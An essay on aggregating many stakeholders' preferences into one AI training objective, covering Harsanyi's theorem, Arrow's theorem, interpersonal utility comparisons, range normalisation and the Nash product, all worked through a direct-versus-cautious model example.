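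The theorem needs more than the requirement that $W$ favour whatever everybody strictly prefers. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) repeats a counterexample by the economist John Weymark, which can be adapted to AI training. Suppose one person wants a direct model, another wants a cautious one, and neither minds whether cautious answers open with the company's slogan. The two never both strictly prefer one lottery to another, so a developer that scores the model purely on slogans never overrides a strict unanimous preference. Yet its objective is not a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Pareto Indifference excludes this objective, because it requires $W$ to rank two lotteries equally whenever every stakeholder is indifferent between them. This is a bigger commitment than it looks, since it also excludes an objective that rewards accuracy in cases where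 no stakeholder cares about accuracy.

### The two behaviours on a graph

We will call the 60% who gain 0.2 from directness the mild people, and the 40% who gain 1 from caution the strong people. On a graph with a mild person's utility on the horizontal axis and a strong person's on the vertical axis, directness is the point (0.2, 0), caution is (0, 1) and refusal is (0, 0). The lotteries between directness and caution fill the line segment that joins them, and lotteries that include refusal fill the triangle underneath.

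| Chance of directness | Mild person's expected utility | Strong person's expected utility | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 83⅓% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |

Every row is Pareto efficient, since moving along the line always costs somebody something. To see which row a weighted sum picks, give each mild person weight $w_m$ and each strong person weight $w_s$. Per head of population, a lottery with probability $p$ of directness scores

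$$0.6\,w_m\,(0.2p)+0.4\,w_s\,(1-p)=0.4\,w_s+p\,(0.12\,w_m-0.4\,w_s).$$

This rises with $p$ only if $w_m/w_s > 0.4/0.12 = 10/3$. The cautious model scores highest below that ratio, the direct model scores highest above it, and every row ties at exactly 10/3. This is the ratio of about 3.3 from the first section, and allowing lotteries doesn't change it.

The supporting-hyperplane result also links efficiency to weighted sums, and people often conflate it with Harsanyi's theorem. Weights define a family of parallel lines on the graph, each joining points with the same weighted sum. As such a line moves outwards, the last points it touches in the feasible set have the highest weighted sum. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each efficient point is a last point of contact for some choice of non-negative weights. *Servant of Many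 Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses this fact for an AI agent that serves two principals, which may be people or organisations. Lotteries guarantee convexity, because the agent can always pick between two policies at random.

Both conditions on the result, positive weights and convexity, matter. Critch and Russell state the result as an equivalence, but a maximiser need not be efficient if some weights are zero. Suppose a long-winded cautious model leaves strong people at 1 and puts mild people at −0.1. If mild people have zero weight, this model ties for the highest weighted sum with the ordinary cautious model, which is better for mild people and no worse for strong people. To see why convexity matters, suppose lotteries are impossible and a half-hearted model gives (0.05, 0.5). Neither of the other two models is better for everyone, so this one is efficient, yet no weights select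 it. If lotteries are allowed, it is no longer efficient, because the lottery in the 25% row of the table gives mild people the same value and strong people 0.75.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the developer has a complete ranking of lotteries, and it yields one set of weights for the whole ranking. The hyperplane result assumes only a single efficient choice, and the weights that support it may differ from those that support another choice. Suppose the developer uses a rule from bargaining theory, which multiplies everybody's expected utilities together and picks the lottery with the largest product. In the example this gives a 60% chance of directness, which is efficient, and the weights that support it are in the ratio 10/3. If mild people gained 0.4 instead of 0.2, the rule would pick the same lottery, but the supporting ratio would fall to 5/3. Each choice maximises some weighted sum,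 but no fixed weights explain both. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule ranks a mixture strictly above either of the things mixed, which breaks the independence axiom in premise 2.

Some people think it is better to toss a coin when two people have equal claims and only one can win, but a weighted sum never strictly favours tossing a coin. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who doubt that a ranking of what is better overall has to obey the same axioms as a rational individual's preferences. The doubt seems serious to me when a model makes one irreversible choice between people, but less serious when a model answers millions of questions, because the developer can balance claims across cases.

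Neither result chooses the weights. Equal weights satisfy every premise above, and so do weights of 4 and 1, which reverse the decision.

### Objectives that nearly respect unanimity

No trained reward will satisfy the Pareto principle exactly, and the last section gave cases in which a fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference. Harsanyi's theorem would be of little use if a tiny violation could leave $W$ nowhere near a weighted sum. Nascimento proves that it can't. Suppose that whenever everybody finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, the objective satisfies

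$$W(x)\ge W(y)-\varepsilon .$$

Then some weighted sum with no negative weights stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of $W$ on every lottery. The converse also holds. When the set of outcomes is finite, the distance from $W$ to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

The factor of one half arises because the gap between $W$ and the best weighted sum varies by at most $\varepsilon$ from its lowest value to its highest, and shifting the constant $c$ centres that range on zero.

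A small violation should only partly reassure a developer, because the weights can still be bad. Suppose an objective scores caution 0.40, directness 0.12 and refusal 0.13, perhaps because the developer added a small bonus for refusing. The largest violation is 0.01, so some weighted sum lies within 0.005 of the objective. But every weighted sum that close gives the mild people a weight of zero. They have so little at stake, on the scale of this objective, that ignoring them produces only a small violation. Nascimento's version for strictly positive weights therefore needs a more demanding condition than a small relaxation of Strong Pareto.

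The other limit is that the violation has to be small for lotteries too, and checking pairs of answers can miss the worst case. In Hollender and Kraiczy's example from the last section, the answers are at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the reward follows the first feature. The reversal they found, between near-copies of an answer, is about half a percent of the reward's range. The violation is larger if we compare (1, 1) with a lottery that gives (2, 1) two times out of three and (0, 0) otherwise. If we read the features as utilities, the larger group, which likes both features equally, is indifferent, and the smaller group, which dislikes the first feature, prefers (1, 1). Yet the lottery's expected reward is higher by a sixth of the reward's range.

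### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and Weymark objected that the theorem does not justify utilitarianism. VNM utilities are numbers that represent how someone ranks lotteries. Their sum is total well-being only if they also measure well-being, and the theorem gives no reason to believe they do.

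In the two-behaviour example, suppose that 0.2 and 1 are the true gains in well-being, and that everyone is risk-averse, with a VNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being. The VNM gains are then about 0.45 and 1. Nobody's preferences between directness and caution have changed, but the weight ratio at which the direct model wins drops from 3.3 to about 1.5. With equal weights, the objective now adds up square roots of well-being, so the same gain in well-being counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and utilitarians reject it.

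Greaves defends Harsanyi by treating the dispute as one about the meaning of "well-being". The objection assumes that the word already had a precise numerical scale, which VNM utility might or might not match. She argues that when utilitarians used the word before decision theory existed, its meaning did not pick out one of several possible scales. They could say that one life went better than another, but their usage didn't settle whether one gain was exactly twice another. If she is right, Harsanyi only needed to make a vague claim precise in one reasonable way and argue for it, which he did.

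I find this persuasive as a defence of Harsanyi but less helpful to a developer, who has to pick a scale whatever the word once meant. Asking people to choose between gambles could yield different numbers from asking how satisfied they are, and the theorem supports adding up only the numbers from gambles. Greaves also sets aside how to compare one person's scale with another's, and premises 1 to 3 don't settle this. We could multiply every mild person's utility by five and divide their weight by five, and $W$ would not change, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has settled which comparisons between people are legitimate.

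### The argument for equal weights

Harsanyi's second argument does supply the weights. In it, an observer must choose between the two models without knowing which person they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If the observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, they compare a 60% chance of gaining 0.2 with a 40% chance of gaining 1. The expected gains are 0.12 and 0.40, the same averages as before. Harsanyi took this observer's choice to be the moral one because ignorance makes it impartial.

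Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people behind a veil of ignorance would protect themselves against the worst position. In the example, applying that rule to final outcomes gives the tie from the first section, while applying it to expected utilities selects the 83⅓% lottery, where each person's expected utility is 0.167. The rule is unappealing because it so heavily favors a model most stakeholders would call erratic. But even if Rawls's rule is wrong, his objection holds if a reasonable observer might be more cautious than Harsanyi allowed.

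The economist John Roemer objects to a different step, denying that what a self-interested person would gamble on tells us what is good overall. The Sen–Weymark objection also applies here, because the observer's choices again reveal VNM utilities. The observer argument also assumes much of what it sets out to show, because the equal weights come from giving the observer an equal chance of being each person. If a developer drew the observer's possible identities only from its annotators, annotators would get equal weights and affected parties would get a weight of zero.

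d'Aspremont and Mongin reach equal weights without the thought experiment. Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of utility functions as given, and Sen complained that the weights might then change whenever the utilities did, in which case the rule is not really utilitarian. They let the utility scales vary while preferences stay fixed, and require $W$ to depend only on the resulting numbers. They then add Anonymity, the condition that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. With Strong Pareto and the independence axiom, this yields a plain unweighted sum. Anonymity is attractive if equal numbers stand for equal amounts of welfare and arbitrary if they don't. It also excludes weights that depend on someone's type, which a developer with private information to deal with may want.

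### People who hold different beliefs

In premises 1 and 2, everybody agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell give an example where they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each *expects* 27, so both prefer that policy. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights on the two owners' utilities can follow it.

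What does deliver it is a set of weights that move. Under an efficient policy, each person's weight is their starting weight multiplied by the probability they had given to what the robot has since observed:

$$w_i(\text{after } o)\;\propto\; w_i\,P_i(o).$$

The policy in effect settles a bet between the owners. If the owners have the same beliefs, all the weights change by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

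The same thing can happen in the two-behaviour example. Suppose mild people think usage of the model is 90% likely to rise in its first month, and strong people think a rise is 20% likely. Whether usage rises doesn't affect anyone's welfare. Everyone starts with equal weight. If usage rises, the ratio of a mild person's weight to a strong person's becomes 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which is above 10/3, so the model should be direct. If usage doesn't rise, the ratio becomes 0.1/0.8 = 1/8, and the model should be cautious.

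| Policy | Mild people expect | Strong people expect |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0 | 1 |
| Direct with a 20% chance, at random | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Direct if usage rises | 0.18 | 0.8 |

Nobody objects to swapping the random lottery for the bet on usage, and the mild people expect to gain a good deal from it. If the true chance of a rise is $q$, the bet yields an average welfare of $0.40-0.28q$, against 0.344 for the lottery. If $q$ is above 20%, the swap lowers average welfare, and it looks good to everybody only because at least one group is wrong about the odds.

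This is the main reason to doubt that an objective should respect unanimity of this kind. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, in an earlier essay that Greaves cites, argue that people have the final say over their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, likewise suggests evaluating everyone's utilities with the agent's probabilities, at least where the agent is better informed than the people it serves. Fixed weights are acceptable again when utilities are evaluated this way.

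Critch and Russell wanted rival companies or states to share one AI system instead of racing to build their own. A party that can walk away from such a deal will judge it by its own beliefs, so shifting weights make sense as terms of the bargain. A developer who wants to know what would be good for stakeholders has a different problem, and for that problem I think Mongin and d'Aspremont are right.

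### People who discount the future differently

Fixed weights cause a similar problem when people differ in patience. Pitis gives the example of an agent that adds up two people's objectives, one for play and one for work. A day of play is worth 0.5, halved for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, multiplied by 0.9 for each day of delay. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 3.20, compared with 3.18 for playing two days first. But if the weights stay the same, the agent faces the same choice tomorrow and again decides to play for one day before working. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

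Pitis proves that this problem is general. If people's discount factors can differ and every person has some influence, no objective with fixed weights satisfies the expected utility axioms, Pareto Indifference and *dynamic consistency*, the condition that today's plan for tomorrow is still the preferred plan when tomorrow comes. Multiplying each person's weight by their own discount factor at every step solves the problem. After one day of play, the weights of 1 and 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play followed by work now scores 2.68, while working straight away scores 2.70, so the agent works as planned.

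With this repair, the ratio between the two weights grows by a factor of 1.8 every day, so after ten days work counts more than 350 times as much as play. An impatient person has little say in the distant future, and people's initial preferences bind everyone who comes later. Pitis therefore proposes a compromise that lets the weights drift back towards their initial values. These problems matter little for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, but more for an agent whose task runs for weeks. A developer could also avoid them by applying one discount factor to everybody, but this overrides people's own attitudes to time, just as using one set of probabilities overrides their beliefs.

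### Are preferences the right input?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that Harsanyi's theorem follows from its premises but denies that anyone should align an AI system with aggregate preferences. Part of its case is about what people's answers mean. Someone may enjoy copyrighted stories from a model and still think that it shouldn't write them. Labels for harmfulness are judgements about whether text meets a standard. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of demeaning remark, giving all their judgements equal weight will train a model that makes such remarks.

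They also doubt premise 1. People often cannot rank two options because the values involved are hard to compare, and comparing across people is harder still. Their practical objections are that nobody could compute the policy that best satisfies all of humanity's preferences, and that no developer has an incentive to build a system that tries to. Instead of aggregation, they want stakeholders to negotiate standards that suit each system's role and that each person has reason to accept.

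The best reply is that the theorem doesn't require the rankings to be preferences, as Greaves remarks in passing. We can read "person $i$ ranks $p$ above $q$" as "$p$ is better for person $i$", whatever makes it better, and the proof still works unchanged. Labels and survey answers are then evidence about what is good for people, and we should correct them where they mislead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for values. They also distinguish the procedure a developer follows from the standard we use to judge the results. A weighted sum of welfare can be the standard even if summing labels is a poor procedure.

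A version of the weighted-sum result holds even when people's rankings are incomplete. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent an undecided person by a set of utility functions, and count a preference only where the whole set agrees. Suppose the mild people could not decide between directness and caution. Then nobody would think the direct model at least as good as the cautious one, but the preference for caution would not be unanimous. Kurata and Nakamura require the social ranking to respect this weaker kind of agreement. They prove that if everybody's utilities rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, the social ranking must include a weighted sum for every combination of utility functions drawn from people's sets. These sums may rank two outcomes differently, which leaves the social ranking undecided between them and gives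 a developer no answer. The result also does not make comparisons between people any easier.

Appealing to betterness doesn't answer the practical objections, which I think succeed against a single system that plans for all of humanity. A company choosing how one model should behave has a far smaller problem, and negotiated standards may well be the best way to solve it. But if the negotiated agreement is Pareto efficient in terms of people's welfare, the hyperplane result implies that it still maximises some weighted sum. For example, if stakeholders settled on the direct model, their agreement would maximise a weighted sum only if each mild person counted at least 10/3 times as much as each strong one.

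## Which comparisons between people's utilities a rule may use

The direct model beats the cautious one once a mild person's weight is more than 10/3 times a strong person's, but that ratio depends on the units used for each person's utility. If a mild person's 0.2 can't be compared with a strong person's 1, the ratio has no clear meaning, and the scale restriction bars a rule from relying on it.

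Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded 2017) set up the framework that economists still use for such restrictions. A *social welfare functional* is a rule that takes everyone's utility functions and returns a ranking of the options. An informational assumption specifies which changes to the utility numbers leave their meaning unchanged. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies them by 1.8 and adds 32. This can change whether "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is true, but not whether "the temperature rose twice as much today as it did yesterday" is true. A social welfare functional respects an informational assumption if its ranking stays the same under every change the assumption permits.

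In the table below, $\alpha$ is any number, $\beta$ is any positive number and $\varphi$ is any increasing function. A subscript $i$ means each person can have a different one.

| Assumption | Permitted change to $u_i$ | What a rule can compare | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | $\varphi_i(u_i)$ | each person's own ranking | one person decides |
| Cardinal, no comparison | $\alpha_i+\beta_i u_i$ | the sizes of one person's own gains | one person decides |
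| Comparable differences | $\alpha_i+\beta u_i$ | one person's gain with another's | weighted sums |
| Comparable levels | $\varphi(u_i)$ | who is better off | mainly maximin and leximin |
| Levels and differences | $\alpha+\beta u_i$ | both of these | sums, maximin, some mixtures |
| Ratio scale, common unit | $\beta u_i$ | both, and distance from a fixed zero | also sums of powers |
| Ratio scale, separate units | $\beta_i u_i$ | proportional gains over a fixed zero | weighted Nash products |

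d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved several of these results. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reviews them together with his own work from 1980. The last column assumes that the rule respects the Pareto principle and meets the other conditions described below, which differ a little from row to row.

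### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 belongs to the first row, where a rule knows only how each person ranks the options. It applies whenever there are at least three options, and it says that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
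- *Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.

The proof is short given a lemma of d'Aspremont and Gevers. They show that under independence and the Strong Pareto condition, a rule can depend only on people's utilities, not on the names of the options. With ordinal information, the rule can use only the order of each person's utilities, so it must resolve in the same way every conflict where the mild people favour one option and the strong people favour the other.

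The conflict can't end in a tie. Suppose directness ties with caution, and consider a better-written direct model that gives mild people 0.3 and strong people 0.1. Both groups prefer it to the ordinary direct model. But mild people still rank it above caution and strong people still rank it below, so it must also tie with caution. The two direct models would then tie with each other, but the Pareto principle requires the better-written one to rank higher. One group therefore wins every conflict of this kind, regardless of what is at stake.

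Suppose the mild people win. Divide them into two halves, A and B, and take three options. Half A ranks them $x$, $y$, $z$, half B ranks them $z$, $x$, $y$, and the strong people rank them $y$, $z$, $x$. All the mild people prefer $x$ to $y$, so $x$ beats $y$. Only half B prefers $z$ to $y$, so if $z$ beats $y$, half B can win against everybody else. If $y$ beats $z$ instead, then $x$ must also beat $z$, because $x$ beats $y$. Only half A prefers $x$ to $z$, so half A can win against everybody else. Repeating the argument with the winning half shrinks the group until it contains one person.

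Majority rule avoids this conclusion only by breaking the first condition. With halves of 30% each, majority preferences among these three options form a cycle, so they give no consistent ranking. This problem does not arise with only two options, but a developer usually has many behaviours to choose from.

### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Cardinal utilities, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, carry more information than a ranking. They can show that someone gains twice as much from one change as from another. Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information alone is not enough to escape the impossibility in Arrow's theorem.

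The reason is the independence condition, which lets a rule use only two of each person's utilities when it compares directness with caution. If a person with mild preferences has utilities of 0.2 and 0, multiplying by 5 turns them into 1 and 0, and other permitted changes can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. Cardinal utilities for a single pair of options therefore contain no more information than a ranking. Comparing the sizes of two gains takes at least three utilities, and the independence condition allows only two.

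Letting the rule use information about three or four options at a time does not help either. Adapting an argument by Julian Blau, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that each of these looser conditions is equivalent to the original one, provided that the rule still leaves out at least one option.

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with this, even though it derives a weighted sum from cardinal utilities alone. It takes one set of preferences as given and shows that *some* weights fit the developer's ranking. Those weights contain the comparison between people that the utilities lack, and they have to change whenever we rescale somebody's utilities. Arrow and Sen want a rule for every set of preferences, and a rule whose weights are fixed in advance cannot make that adjustment.

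### Comparable differences

Suppose a one-unit gain means the same for everybody, but nobody can say who is better off overall. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that adding up utilities with equal weights is the only rule that satisfies independence, Strong Pareto and Anonymity. Roberts notes that dropping Anonymity also allows weighted sums.

Their proof uses two operations that leave the ranking unchanged. Anonymity lets us reorder each list of utilities, and comparable differences let us subtract a separate constant from each person's utilities. Suppose two options give two people utilities of (4, 1) and (2, 3), which both total 5. In ascending order, the lists are (1, 4) and (2, 3). Subtracting 1 from the first entries and 3 from the second leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the same list in a different order, so the options must tie. The same procedure works for any two lists with equal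 totals. Together with the Pareto principle, this implies that when totals differ, the option with the larger total ranks higher.

Machine learning researchers often adopt this rule without discussing it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that maximising any unweighted average, such as a classifier's accuracy, already involves a choice about how to distribute benefits among people.

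A sum requires more than knowing whose gain is larger. A strong person gains more from caution than a mild person gains from directness, but this doesn't settle the choice. It would still be true if mild people gained 0.9 instead of 0.2, and directness would then win by 0.54 to 0.40. Roberts shows that if a rule may use only the order of people's gains between the two options it is comparing, the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives equal weight to two people and ignores everybody else.

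A developer can use other options to find the missing sizes. For example, a 20% chance of caution instead of directness is worth 0.2 to a strong person, the same amount a mild person gains from directness. If the developer knows these two gains are equal, they can infer that the strong person's full gain is five times the mild person's. The standard theory allows this because it applies the independence condition only after someone has assigned the numbers.

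### Comparable levels and a fixed zero

In the reverse case, where only levels are comparable, a developer can say who is better off but cannot compare gains. Suppose an option raises a badly off person's utility by 0.01 and lowers a well-off person's by 0.9, leaving the second person ahead. Applying the same increasing function to everybody's utility can make the first change larger than the second, so the rule can use only how people rank by utility, not the size of either change.

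d'Aspremont and Gevers show how far this goes. They add Anonymity and a separability condition, which stops people who are indifferent among all the options from affecting the ranking. In a conflict between two people like the one above, the rule must then either always side with the worse-off person or always side with the better-off one. A mild fairness condition excludes the second possibility. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proves that a principle of equity for two-person conflicts carries over to conflicts of any size. Someone at the bottom can therefore outweigh everybody else together, however little that person gains.

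The resulting rule is *leximin*. It ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. *Maximin*, the Rawlsian rule from the first section, compares only the worst-off. Maximin ties the two pure behaviours, but leximin ranks directness above caution because directness leaves 40% of people at 0 and caution leaves 60%.

Comparing both levels and differences of utility allows a wider choice of rules, though Roberts finds the choice narrower than economists tend to assume. Suppose a rule of this kind treats the utilities (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. It must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equally good as (10, 10), because in each case the first person loses one unit for every two the second gains. A developer therefore cannot choose a rule that accepts small inequalities but resists large ones. The rule also cannot behave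 differently in a population where everybody is miserable, because adding the same amount to every utility must leave its rankings unchanged.

A fixed zero relaxes this second limit. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes rules that add up powers of utility, $\sum_i u_i^{\,r}$, and can give extra weight to utilities below zero. An objective that treats harming someone as worse than failing to help them needs such a zero. With positive powers below 1, large gains count for less. In the example, directness scores $0.6\times0.2^r$ and caution scores 0.4, so caution wins until $r$ falls to about 0.25. Below that, directness wins, as the score comes close to counting how many people gain anything at all.

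### Five rules and the two-behaviour example

The table applies five rules to the two-behaviour example. If the model is direct with probability $p$, a mild person's expected utility is $0.2p$ and a strong person's is $1-p$. The fourth column repeats the calculation with every mild person's utilities multiplied by five.

| Rule | Calculation | Chance of caution | Chance if mild people's numbers are ×5 | Comparison it assumes |
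|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60% against 40% | 0 | 0 | none; each person has one vote |
| Sum after rescaling to 0–1 | $0.6\times1 > 0.4\times1$ | 0 | 0 | everybody's full range matters equally |
| Raw sum | $0.6\times0.2 < 0.4\times1$ | 1 | 0 | gains have a common unit |
| Nash product | $(0.2p)^{0.6}(1-p)^{0.4}$ is highest at $p=0.6$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | none between units; a fixed zero for each person |
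| Maximin | $0.2p=1-p$ at $p=5/6$ | 1/6 | 1/2 | levels of expected utility |

The Nash product, the bargaining rule from the last section, peaks where the derivative of its logarithm is zero. This gives $0.6/p=0.4/(1-p)$, so $p=0.6$. The exponents are the two groups' shares of the population, which is equivalent to multiplying one factor for each person. Picking a person at random and giving them their favourite behaviour leads to the same answer.

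Maximin again picks the lottery with an 83⅓% chance of directness. This result depends heavily on assuming that everyone starts from the same level. Suppose the strong people would be at 5 and the mild people at 10 without these gains. Maximin's choice would then depend only on the strong people's utilities, and it would always choose caution. If the starting levels were reversed, it would always choose directness, even though each strong person would lose five times as much as each mild person gained.

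Measured with the original numbers, average welfare is 0.40 under the raw sum, 0.232 under the Nash product, 0.167 under maximin and 0.12 under the first two rules. The raw sum's higher average is a reason to prefer it only if the original numbers share a common unit, which is the point in dispute.

### The case for rescaling to 0–1

Range normalisation sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1 before adding:

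$$\tilde u_i(a)=\frac{u_i(a)-\min_b u_i(b)}{\max_b u_i(b)-\min_b u_i(b)} .$$

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, show that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They argue that if comparisons between people must rest on preferences alone, the rule must give up Arrow's independence condition. Only someone's comparisons of $x$ and $y$ with other options can reveal how strongly they prefer $x$ to $y$, and independence makes a rule disregard those comparisons. They therefore drop mainly the part of the condition that prevents a rule from responding to the strength of preferences.

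Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. If someone is indifferent between a middling option and a lottery with a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, their preference for the best option over the middling one has strength 0.3. Under the new axiom, society must be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. The two preferences must then cancel in Harsanyi's weighted sum, and because they are equally strong, they cancel only if the two people's weights are equal.

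The rule is attractive for a developer because it uses only information that each person could reveal by choosing between gambles. It also prevents the exaggeration described earlier, in which one person turned the decision by claiming a gain of 3.1 instead of 0.2. After rescaling, both claims become 1. (With more than two options, people can still misreport where the middle ones lie.)

The objection to treating everyone's range of utility as equal is that one person's range may really be larger than another's. Karni and Weymark accept that their measure treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't, and defend this as an ethical judgement. But people with mild preferences hardly mind which model they get, and treating their range as equal to that of people with strong preferences removes the reason for choosing caution. With two options, the gap in utility between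 them becomes 1 for everyone who has a preference, so the rule is a majority vote among those people.

The result also depends on which options are on the list. For example, suppose the list gains a sarcastic model that gives mild people a utility of −0.8 and strong people 0. Nobody prefers it to the direct model, but mild people's utilities now range from −0.8 to 0.2, so after rescaling, caution scores 0.8 for them and directness scores 1.

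| | Direct | Cautious | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild people, rescaled | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Strong people, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0 |

Caution now wins because of an option that nobody would choose. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the weights. A long, fixed list that includes the worst things the model might do would reduce this problem. But the rule would then count the worst outcome for a casual user as heavily as the worst outcome for a patient whose treatment depends on the model's answer.

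Range normalisation is easier to defend as an estimate. Roberts interprets the Borda count as one. If a utilitarian knows only how people rank the options, and has no reason to think that one step in a ranking is larger than another, then treating all steps as equal gives the best guess at total welfare. This is a better argument for the rule implicit in pooled preference labels than the usual argument, which treats disagreement as noise. But an estimate should change with better information, so a developer with good evidence that some people have more at stake has no reason to keep everyone's ranges equal.

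### The Nash product and its disagreement point

The Nash product is another way to avoid comparing units. If we multiply one person's gains by five, the product for every option grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses this property to measure how much welfare people lose when each acts selfishly. In one of its games, tripling a player's payoffs leaves the selfish outcome unchanged. The ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare at that outcome rises from 3/2 to 13/8 if welfare is a sum, but stays at 9/4 if it is a Nash product. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Nash product for sharing resources such as priority lanes on a motorway. Drivers' urgency may not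 be comparable there, and money is a disputed common unit because drivers differ in wealth.

The product does need a zero. Suppose we add 1 to every mild person's utility and leave the zero where it was. The rule now maximises $(1+0.2p)^{0.6}(1-p)^{0.4}$, which is highest at $p=0$, so the model is always cautious. To prevent this, the rule measures each person's gain from a *disagreement point*, the outcome if no agreement is reached. Adding a constant to someone's utility then raises their utility at the outcome and at the disagreement point by the same amount, so their gain doesn't change.

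A shared zero doesn't help a rule compare people's utilities if that zero can move. Suppose we may shift everybody's utilities by the same amount and rescale each person's separately. If we add 1 to everybody's, double the first person's, subtract 1 from everybody's, and then halve the first person's, the first person's utilities end up 0.5 higher and nobody else's change. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in general that a shared but movable zero gives a rule no more information than no comparison at all. The disagreement point therefore has to be a particular outcome, and that outcome then affects the ranking of every other pair of outcomes. Shilov and colleagues weaken Arrow's independence condition to allow one such reference outcome, which is how their rule escapes his theorem.

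In bargaining between companies or states, the disagreement point is what happens if the talks fail. An AI model has no equally obvious disagreement point, and the one chosen affects the result.

| Disagreement point | Mild, strong | Chance of caution |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to answer | 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| An earlier model that is direct half the time and otherwise refuses | 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |
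| An earlier model that is always direct | 0.2, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the mild people already have half of what they want, and the Nash product divides only the remaining gain. In the third row, any move towards caution would hurt the mild people, so the rule keeps the existing model. If that model is unfair to the strong people, the rule preserves the unfairness.

For affected parties, life without the model seems the more defensible disagreement point, since they never agreed to the earlier version. But the Nash product works properly only when everybody gains relative to that point. Shilov and colleagues assume everybody does, because any share of a resource beats getting nothing. A widely used model will leave somebody worse off than if it didn't exist, which makes that person's gain negative, and multiplying two negative gains would produce a positive score. A developer would have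 to limit the rule to stakeholders who can all gain, or find another way to protect the rest.

Like range normalisation, the Nash product ignores differences in stakes even when they are real. If each strong person gained 1,000 from caution instead of 1, the chance of caution would still be 0.4. This is reasonable if the 1,000 reflects only the scale each person uses, but not if it represents avoiding a serious injury.

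### When the comparison is uncertain

The strictest informational assumptions treat comparisons between people's utilities as meaningless. Roberts distinguishes this from the case where the comparisons are meaningful but the information needed to make them is missing, which is usually the developer's situation. Some facts presumably bear on whether a patient has more at stake in a medical answer than someone asking out of curiosity, even if the developer doesn't have them.

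Sen proposed a way to use such rough comparisons. Roberts quotes Sen's example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. This judgment doesn't require an exact exchange rate between Nero's utility and another Roman's. Sen's method ranks one option above another only if its total utility is higher at every exchange rate that seems reasonable.

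In the two-behaviour example, if one unit on a mild person's scale is worth $k$ units on a strong person's, directness scores $0.12k$ and caution scores 0.40. If the developer is confident that $k$ is no more than 3, caution wins across the whole range, because directness scores at most 0.36. If $k$ could be as high as 4, the method leaves the two behaviours unranked, and the developer must narrow the range or choose using its best estimate of $k$.

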